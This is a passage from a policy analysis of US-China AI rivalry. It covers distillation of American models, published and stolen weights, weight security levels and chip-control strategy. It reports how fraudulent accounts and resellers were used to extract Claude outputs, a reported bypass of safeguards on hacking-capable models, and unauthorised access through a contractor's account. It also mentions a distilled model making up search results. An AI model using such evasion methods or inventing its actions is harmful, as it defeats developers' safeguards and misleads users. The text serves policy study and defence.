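Chinese companies can also evade the test of where a customer is headquartered. The start-up behind Manus moved from China to Singapore within months of launching its product, and a company that moves its parent company in the same way is no longer clearly Chinese under the rule. Shell companies can hide a Chinese parent, and a supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. BIS requires careful checks of direct and indirect ownership, but a Malaysian data centre is less able than a government to trace a hidden owner.

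The control also exempts systems that recommend products or videos on shopping and social media sites. Some of the same chips can train language models, so an inspector would have to know what the chips were calculating as well as who had rented them. The control covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not obviously apply to a Chinese customer who rents chips located in the United States.

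Data centres already serving Chinese companies have until February to obtain a licence. Pre-training takes weeks or months, so a developer with a run under way in November may be able to finish it and transfer the weights to China before the deadline.

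## Training on the answers of American models

A developer that is short of chips can save some computing by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. American companies distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They accuse Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT and Gemini without permission, through networks of fraudulent accounts.

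### From probabilities to plain text

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert traces the term to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. Their method relies on the fact that a model does not simply pick an answer. A language model gives each possible next word a score, z, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>z<sub>i</sub>/T</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>z<sub>j</sub>/T</sup>

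T is a setting called temperature, which is normally 1. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, while a half-trained student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The training software adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss

L = −Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln q<sub>i</sub>

where p stands for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's. Here the loss is 0.74. It can't fall below 0.38, which it reaches when the student gives exactly the teacher's probabilities. The student therefore learns the right answer and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne, which an answer key would not tell it.

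Raising T to 2 flattens the teacher's probabilities to 69%, 21% and 10%, so the student learns more from the unlikely answers. If the developer also knows the correct answer, c, the full loss combines the two sources:

L = −αT<sup>2</sup> Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub> ln q<sub>i</sub> − (1 − α) ln q<sub>c</sub>

The number α sets how much weight the teacher gets. The first term uses temperature T for both models, and the second uses a temperature of 1. Multiplying by T<sup>2</sup> makes up for the smaller adjustments that a high temperature produces.

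Customers of a paid service can't use this method, because the service does not give them the probabilities it requires. They get text, which they can turn into training data:

1. The developer collects prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It discards bad answers, for example those with the wrong result or code that does not run.
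4. It trains the student to predict each saved answer, one token at a time.

If x is the prompt and y<sub>t</sub> is the answer's token number t, the loss is now

L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> ln q(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t−1</sub>)

This is the ordinary pre-training loss, applied to text that the teacher generated. In the Australian example, the developer sees only "Canberra". The loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and falls to zero if the student gives that answer a probability of 1. The developer could estimate the teacher's probabilities by asking the same question many times, since about eight answers in 100 would be "Sydney", but it would have to pay for every answer.

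The teacher can also tidy up existing data, write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. Lambert thinks most distillation is the fairly harmless tidying kind and prefers to call the whole practice "synthetic data".

### What a student can and cannot learn

Distillation works best for a narrow skill that the teacher has and the student lacks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looked at what happened when DeepSeek used its R1 model to teach Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The students reached a given score on a mathematics test with less than a hundredth of the pre-training compute they would otherwise have needed. On graduate-level science questions the saving was only several-fold. Small students also learned much less than large ones:

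| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Factual knowledge seems to transfer less well than reasoning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts.

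Imitating a teacher's answers also doesn't replace the long reinforcement learning that the best models now go through afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and gets a score, and training then adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts must come from the student itself, so the developer still needs chips, suitable tasks and software to run them. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes training on a teacher's answers as the start of a long process. The strongest model isn't always the best teacher, and some teachers unexpectedly make their students worse.

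A model trained on another model's answers can pick up traits that nobody intended to teach it. Some Chinese models tend to call themselves Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. This tendency is reasonable evidence that Claude's text was in the training data, but not that the developer bought it, since people have posted a great deal of Claude's output online.

### Training Qwen on o1's answers

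The best-documented Chinese example is *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2024), in which a team mostly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained a model on the answers of OpenAI's o1 models within weeks of their release. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of o1's reasoning, so the team had to prompt the models carefully to get longer explanations.

In one experiment they chose about 5,000 good answers to mathematics problems, in which the model reconsidered and corrected its own steps. They had GPT-4o mini translate these into Chinese, which gave them 10,750 question-and-answer pairs in the two languages. They then trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a finished Alibaba model with 72 billion weights, on the pairs and compared it with the original:

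| Test | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General questions, Auto-J set | 81.6 | 88.0 |
| General questions, LIMA set | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| Resisting false premises (Chinese) | 89.7 | 92.7 |
| Short factual questions (English) | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| Short factual questions (Chinese) | 47.1 | 45.8 |
| General factual questions (Chinese) | 69.1 | 62.7 |
| Safety, average of three sets | 94.3 | 93.0 |

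The training data contained only mathematics, yet the model got better at answering general questions, many of which involved long-term planning. It had learned a way of working through problems rather than more facts, and its longer answers left more room for error. It sometimes made up the results of searches it had not run. The gains on general questions are the least certain because they are based on three experts' marks on only 100 questions.

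The paper's best-known result came from a separate experiment, in which the team trained a different Qwen model on tens of thousands of examples. The model solved 13 of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, against 12 for o1-preview. A lead of one problem means little, and *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out that the teacher model was o1-mini, which solved 21.

Huang and colleagues concluded that a student model can never really surpass the teacher model whose answers it is trained on. Lambert disagrees. He notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, and he thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A student that goes on to learn from its own attempts has no fixed limit on its ability, but imitation alone is a poor way to overtake other models.

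### The accusations of 2026

American complaints began with DeepSeek. In 2024 Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. In February 2026 OpenAI wrote to members of a House committee, saying it had seen evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", Defense One (2026) reported.

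On 23 February Anthropic accused three companies of training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies used resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts. In a letter to senators dated 10 June, it made a larger accusation against Alibaba, covering 22 April to 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*.

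| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering, multi-step tasks |

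Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, technical infrastructure and data attached to the requests, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Some of that data led to particular DeepSeek researchers, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These details make it unlikely that Anthropic mistook ordinary use for a campaign. But the evidence comes from Anthropic's own logs, and the company competes with those it accused and has long campaigned for tighter chip controls. The three companies named in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

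The White House made the same complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memorandum that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. He named no company. China's embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

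In July Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The timing also casts some doubt on Kratsios's claim, because Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot released K3. Lambert thinks training on Fable 5's answers probably had no effect on K3.

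China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July that the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also said that many American companies distil Chinese models.

The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September in an advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the American models each allegedly used. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the advisory lists 18 models for Moonshot, including Fable 5. Z.ai allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese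 AI firms*. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out what the company spent on distilled data.

The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not say that the government ordered them. The commerce ministry replied the next day that distillation is a neutral technique in common use, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)).

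### What Chinese documents show

Reuters found evidence that does not depend on American companies or agencies. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and published the results in November in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Alibaba researchers, for example, openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a small model to coordinate AI agents.

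The documents show that distillation in China has spread from universities into ordinary industry. The government encourages the technique as a way to put cheap AI into factories, but its documents contain no instruction for companies to use American models as teachers. A paper on a small Qwen model also can't show how Alibaba trained its largest one.

Reuters also reported that American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting in cases that amounted to intellectual property theft, but it made no concrete commitment.

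### Whether distillation is theft

Distillation itself is not illegal, and even Kratsios has called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. A case against a Chinese developer must therefore rest on how it got the answers or what it had agreed to do with them.

The most straightforward legal argument against such training is breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. A developer that breaks these terms can lose its account and be sued. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so a company that trains on answers someone else has posted online may not be in breach. An American company would also have trouble collecting damages in China.

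Copyright helps the American companies very little. In the United States it protects only works with a human author, as a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and a model's answers generally have no human author. It also protects only a particular text, not the skill that produced it. OpenAI's terms give customers whatever rights the company has in the answers.

Whether trade-secret law applies is less certain. A trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. An answer that a company sells to any paying customer hardly qualifies, but the hidden reasoning behind the answer might. American law allows reverse engineering but treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, so the use of fraudulent accounts would strengthen a claim. Just Security's article, which favours sanctions,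 calls it a "novel question" whether model outputs taken in bulk can be trade secrets. It suggests that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American law against unauthorised access to computers, may fit better. Prosecutors could rarely bring a defendant in China to court under either law.

If Anthropic's account is accurate, the accused companies used deception and broke its terms. No court has ruled that this was theft, and even American officials, speaking in Chengdu, said only that some of the activity could amount to theft.

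American AI companies are also poorly placed to complain about copying, since they trained their models on other people's writing and face lawsuits over it. Just Security replies that those lawsuits can proceed in American courts, and that the government's security interest does not depend on the companies' innocence. That interest may justify government action, but it does not make a breach of contract theft.

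The Chinese ministry's charge of double standards is only partly right. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. This was lawful because Moonshot had published the model for others to use.

### Whether it explains the narrow gap

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have come so close to American ones. The September advisory calls it "the core" of the companies' strategy. But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

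The amounts of text are large enough to matter in training. At Lambert's assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have obtained roughly 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert helped to build, used about 20 billion at the comparable stage of training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert calls negligible, would come to 1.5 billion to 4 billion tokens on the same assumption. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion have been enough to distil R1 into another model, so the effect was not necessarily small, although substantially changing a model as large as DeepSeek's V4 would take much more text than that.

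Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. Distillation could therefore close a good part of such a gap, but not all of it.

Distillation probably contributes a shrinking share of a model's final ability, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of it. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that answers from frontier models are a very good starting point for reasoning but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, losing access to American models would be a temporary setback, worst for independent developers that lack the data of companies like ByteDance or Xiaomi.

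These are all informed guesses. The best evidence would be a developer's training records, or a long period in which a company lost access and its progress could be compared with its rivals'. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, written in the spring by a supporter of sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular company. The public evidence supports only the claim that distillation helps, perhaps considerably, although the September advisory asserts that it is central.

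### Whether it strips out safeguards

Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Kratsios went further in his memorandum, writing that the campaigns let foreign actors "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

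Training on an American model's answers can leave out its safeguards, but "strip" is a misleading word for this because nothing is removed. Filters and account monitoring run on the American company's servers and were never part of the answers. Other safeguards, such as refusing dangerous requests, are behaviors of the model itself, and a student model can learn them only if its training data includes refusals. A developer that collects only answers to programming questions will get few of these. The student model then has whatever protections its own developer gives it.

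The Shanghai experiment gives some idea of how distillation affects a model that already had safety training. The model's score on one set of 200 safety questions fell from 92% to 86.5%, or by 11 answers. On another set it rose by three answers, and on a third it stayed at 100%. The drop was small and could be partly chance, but the training data was only harmless mathematics. A developer that wants a safe model has to test it again after distillation. None of this shows that Chinese developers distil in order to remove protections.

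Military use is a better-supported worry. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train domestic systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* also lists public surveillance and cyber operations as uses, but its description covers both proposed systems and those in use.

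### Attempts to stop it and what they cost

AI companies try to detect distillation by looking for large numbers of similar requests from accounts that act together. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which false customers used most. Honest students and small companies must now provide more proof of who they are before they get access.

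Even an accurate detector would wrongly accuse many people, because distillers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and that its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 22,500 distillers and 99,750 honest customers, so more than four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. These errors matter because the advisory recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web points out that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A programmer or a doctor could act on those answers, whereas a customer whose account was closed could at least appeal.

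Companies can also hide more of their models' reasoning. Lambert thinks Google probably stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, which researchers had been using in their own work, because it feared distillation. A company could go further and offer its best model only inside its own products. That would make distillation harder, but other businesses couldn't build on the model.

Sharing warnings would help companies deal with distillers who move from one service to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already do some of this through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, their lawyers worry that sharing such information with competitors could break antitrust law. The article proposes official guidance like that of 2014, when American regulators said antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing data on cyberattacks. More sharing would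 also increase the risk to customers, since one company's mistake could lead all of them to reject the same customer.

The government's existing tools are poorly suited to stopping unauthorised distillation. Export controls do not cover it, as Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune. BIS can put a company on the Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may send it but does not stop the company from querying a model through an intermediary. BIS listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the September advisory accuses the same company, now called Z.ai, of distilling American models well into 2026.

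The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April 2026. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies responsible for such training and the networks that supply them with accounts, and would create a public list of offenders. Officials would then vote on whether to add the offenders to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property in the United States but would not have to, which leaves room to bargain with a company that agrees to stop.

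Freezing the accused companies' property could harm many American businesses. Some have built products on these companies' open-weight models and might no longer be allowed to pay for hosting or support. Cloud companies would have to screen more of their customers. According to the Chinese commerce ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Beijing could also retaliate with its controls on rare earths, which would hurt manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

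Lambert doubts that any of these measures could stop distillation altogether while American companies sell access to their best models, and expects limits on chip sales to have a much larger effect. Anthropic sees distillation and chip limits as connected, because collecting and training on millions of answers also takes advanced chips. Chip limits would slow that training, but they would also give developers more reason to buy answers produced on someone else's chips.

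## Published and stolen model weights

A copy of a model's weights gives its holder the whole model, whereas distillation transfers only part of the model's skill through its answers. The holder can run the model on its own chips, where the original developer cannot monitor requests or close the account. The holder can also see the exact probabilities behind every word and any reasoning that the developer hides from customers, so it can distil the model far more efficiently than a customer could. It can also train the model further. Jin and colleagues compared official open-weight releases with versions that other developers had retrained, and found that the best retrained versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, with the biggest gains among small models.

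Nobody can take back a model's weights once thousands of people have copied them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warns that a terrorist group with the weights of an advanced model could permanently have all of the model's capabilities.

Anyone who holds a model's weights still needs chips to run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the three terabytes of weights in Kimi K3.1 Pro fill at least 38 of them, which requires five servers with eight chips each. At $50,000 per chip, the hardware for a single copy costs about $2 million.

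The file also leaves out the training data and most of the know-how behind the model, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) treats as something to protect separately. A Chinese developer that stole the best American model today would gain the three to eight months by which Chinese models trail, and perhaps more if the model was unreleased. It would then have to build the successor itself. The theft would be worth much more if the model could do AI research, because the developer could use it to help build the successor.

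### ChatBIT

The best-known military use of published American weights is ChatBIT, which Pomfret and Pang (2024) described in the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Six researchers from three Chinese institutions presented it in a June 2024 paper. Two of the institutions belong to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. The researchers further trained a 13-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama on 100,000 military dialogue records to make a tool that could process intelligence and answer questions for people planning operations. They hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions.

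ChatBIT was probably weak, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 230 times as many weights. The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they did not say how they measured this or whether the armed forces had ever used the tool. Reuters could not confirm the tool's abilities.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens that go into most models. This is true but a little misleading, because Meta had already done the expensive pre-training, and adapting a finished model takes far less data. The Shanghai team that trained Qwen on o1's answers noticeably changed the model's behaviour with fewer than 11,000 examples. The main benefit of getting someone else's weights is being able to skip pre-training.

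Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Llama's terms banned military use and espionage, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them against a laboratory in Beijing. According to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes*, Meta then revised the policy. The change let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama but did not remove anyone else's access.

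Besides ChatBIT, Pomfret and Pang found a paper by two researchers at a state aircraft maker who had used Llama to work on electronic warfare, and another on police intelligence. All of this dates from 2024, when Llama was among the best open-weight models. The best ones are now Chinese, so a Chinese military researcher would have little reason to adapt an American one.

### American products on Chinese weights

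American companies now also use Chinese weights. In June 2026 Lindy, an American start-up that makes an AI assistant, replaced Claude entirely with DeepSeek, according to Quartz (2026). eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* reports that the switch cut Lindy's costs for running models by 90%. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has said that the company relies heavily on Qwen. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 under a licensing deal, according to a separate Quartz article.

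Estimates of how widely Chinese models are used depend on what is counted. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models, Chinese models handled 4.5% of tokens in the first half of 2025. Between 8 February and early July 2026, American companies sent Chinese models more than 30% of their tokens every week, with a peak of 46%. By August the share was 60%. In mid-July the five most used models on the site were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

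Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending. In July, only 6.1% of the customers that paid for AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5% in January. OpenAI and Anthropic still took most of the business.

Price explains part of the difference. OpenRouter's analyst says the open Chinese models cost 60 to 90% less than the top American ones. If a Chinese token costs a quarter as much as an American one, 60% of the tokens accounts for about 27% of the spending. OpenRouter also attracts developers who switch between models, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp's figure understates Chinese use because it misses companies that download a model and run it on their own machines. Chinese models are probably common among American start-ups but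 still a minority choice in American business as a whole.

Companies may also use Chinese models without disclosing it. Jin and colleagues found that American patents often mention Llama, ChatGPT and Claude but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek, even though researchers at American companies discuss the Chinese models in their papers. Companies that run the weights themselves send no data to China, but customers and regulators may still object to a Chinese model's name.

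Cursor's Composer 2 shows how hard it has become to say whose technology a model is. Cursor, an American company, developed it from weights that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had trained. Moonshot relied on published American research, including the transformer, and, if Anthropic's accusation is right, on millions of Claude's answers. "Our technology" could refer to the country where someone invented the method, the company that trained the model, or the government that can stop others from using it. Export controls depend on that last power, which neither government has over published weights.

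### Whether to restrict publication

The main reason to restrict publication is that mistakes cannot be undone. If people discover after a release that a model can help build a biological weapon, the developer cannot withdraw the model or reliably repair its safeguards. Licence terms did not stop researchers from building ChatBIT. Dangerous abilities also reach the public quickly, as GLM-5.3's hacking ability showed.

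American officials gave the main arguments for allowing open-weight models in January 2025, when they decided not to restrict them. Small research groups use published weights to study safety and to build defences against cyberattacks. Small companies use them for products that the leading developers lack the expertise to make, such as some of the best translation software. The officials judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", partly because open models were weaker than closed ones. The Trump administration went further in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for "leading open models founded on American values", according to Arab News' *As US battles China on AI, some companies choose Chinese*.

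A ban on American open weights would now do very little to deny technology to China. It would withhold models that are weaker than China's own and leave American start-ups more dependent on Qwen and Kimi. This would change only if an American company wanted to publish a model clearly better than any open model already available.

Terrorists and criminals can misuse a dangerous model no matter who published it. An American ban could not stop the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai from releasing one, so a restriction meant to prevent misuse would need Beijing's cooperation. A developer acting alone can at least delay a release until defenders have had time to prepare.

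### The American control on weights

BIS's January 2025 control covered the closed weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers would need about 70 million hours to do that many, so 30,000 H100s would need roughly three months. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used about 4% as many chip-hours.

Anyone sending such weights abroad would have needed a licence. BIS planned to refuse most applications, but it made an exception for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies if they met certain security requirements. The rule also applied to foreign models trained on chips covered by American export law. Customers anywhere could still use a model over the internet. Developers could also retrain an open model without making it subject to the rule, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit.

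BIS also exempted any closed model that was no more capable than the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal it. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot would therefore have freed some older American weights from control each time it published a stronger model. Because open models were about three months behind, the rule would have covered a typical leading model for only about that long.

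The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, and its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it in November 2026, along with the control on weights. The practical loss is modest, because American developers already had commercial reasons not to send their best weights to China, and a licence requirement does not stop theft. But the government did give up a way to make companies protect weights that they store in data centres abroad.

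On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Someone had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, and the letter departed from its earlier advice on remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

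The department withdrew the letter about three weeks after sending it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "a license is no longer required", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then, the episode had left many businesses looking for alternatives, according to Quartz. Published weights appeal to customers who have just lost a model overnight, because nobody can recall them.

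### Guarding closed weights

The usual yardstick for protecting unpublished weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. In it Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop:

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Approximate effort behind such an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
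| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the same agencies | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A developer can start by keeping few copies of the weights, storing them on closely monitored machines, and giving few employees access to them. It can also encrypt the weights while the chips are using them and hire outsiders to test its defences. The higher levels require measures that slow ordinary work, such as isolating networks from the internet.

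One defence against theft is to limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the outgoing connection carries one megabyte a second. A token is about four bytes of text, so the service can still send its customers 250,000 tokens a second. But three terabytes of weights would take 35 days to copy out, even if the thief had the whole connection, compared with 40 minutes over an ordinary 10-gigabit line. The developer would have weeks to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the building also needs physical security.

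Leading AI companies are at roughly level 3, according to the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, but they have not published enough for an outsider to check this. Anthropic has been among the more specific. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out the stricter standard for protecting weights that the company adopted when it released Claude Opus 4. That standard is meant to stop most attackers, but the 2025 version explicitly excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic, the attackers who matter most in a contest with China. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, still describes the company's models as well protected against "most attackers" and says the company cannot promise a specific level of effectiveness.

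Stronger protection is expensive, and a company that pays for it alone may fall behind its rivals. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now recommends RAND's level 4 for the whole industry but no longer commits to reaching it itself. The new policy is honest about the incentives, but it leaves nobody bound to act first. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, calls for government help and proposes a national effort to reach level 5.

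No developer appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. The nearest cases are leaks. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's first Llama weights online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French company Mistral admitted that a customer's employee had leaked an older model. Other intruders have gained information or access rather than weights. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and reportedly took information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's account and could use the model until Anthropic cut it off, but there is no sign that the group obtained a copy.

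The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer might not notice a theft. A company that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a foreign intelligence agency would be very unlikely to announce its success.

By its own dates, Anthropic may have little time to secure its model weights. It thinks its systems could do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, when a stolen copy would be far more valuable than it is now. It aims to improve security broadly by 1 July 2027. In May it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon, though it had done less work on the corresponding physical security.

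## Whether to deny China technology or keep it dependent

No government can take back model weights once people have copied them, so American policy concentrates on the chips that Chinese developers need for their next models. Some people in Washington want to keep the United States ahead by denying China the best chips, so that its developers fall further behind. Others want to do so by selling China enough of them that its developers keep relying on American suppliers.

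### The argument for denial

Anthropic made the case for denial in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper published in May. Its argument has four premises:

- Compute limits how capable a developer's models can be.
- The United States and its allies control the chokepoints in the supply of compute.
- China cannot replace what they withhold before AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance between countries.
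- A longer lead is worth more than the lost sales and other costs.

Anthropic estimates that if Washington closed the remaining loopholes and curbed distillation, the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It fears that a Chinese government with the best AI would automate repression and become a more dangerous hacker and military opponent. It also expects a close race to push companies in both countries into releasing models without enough testing.

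People who don't sell AI models have made similar arguments. In 2025, former officials from the first Trump administration wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposing chip sales to China, which they called "a strategic misstep", according to Phenomenal World (2025). CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes export controls as half of a strategy in which the United States limits China's compute while building up its own.

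Anthropic stands to gain commercially. Its customers can switch to Chinese models that cost far less, as the start-up Lindy did, so anything that slows Moonshot or DeepSeek makes it easier for Anthropic to maintain Claude's price. Anthropic also needs many chips, so it benefits if fewer go to China.

### The argument for dependence

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of selling. He and others who favour it argue that:

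- Chinese developers who use American chips write their software for them, which makes switching expensive.
- Chinese sales help pay for American research.
- Imports take customers away from Huawei and slow the growth of Chinese substitutes.
- A country that relies on American suppliers has more to lose from a quarrel with Washington.

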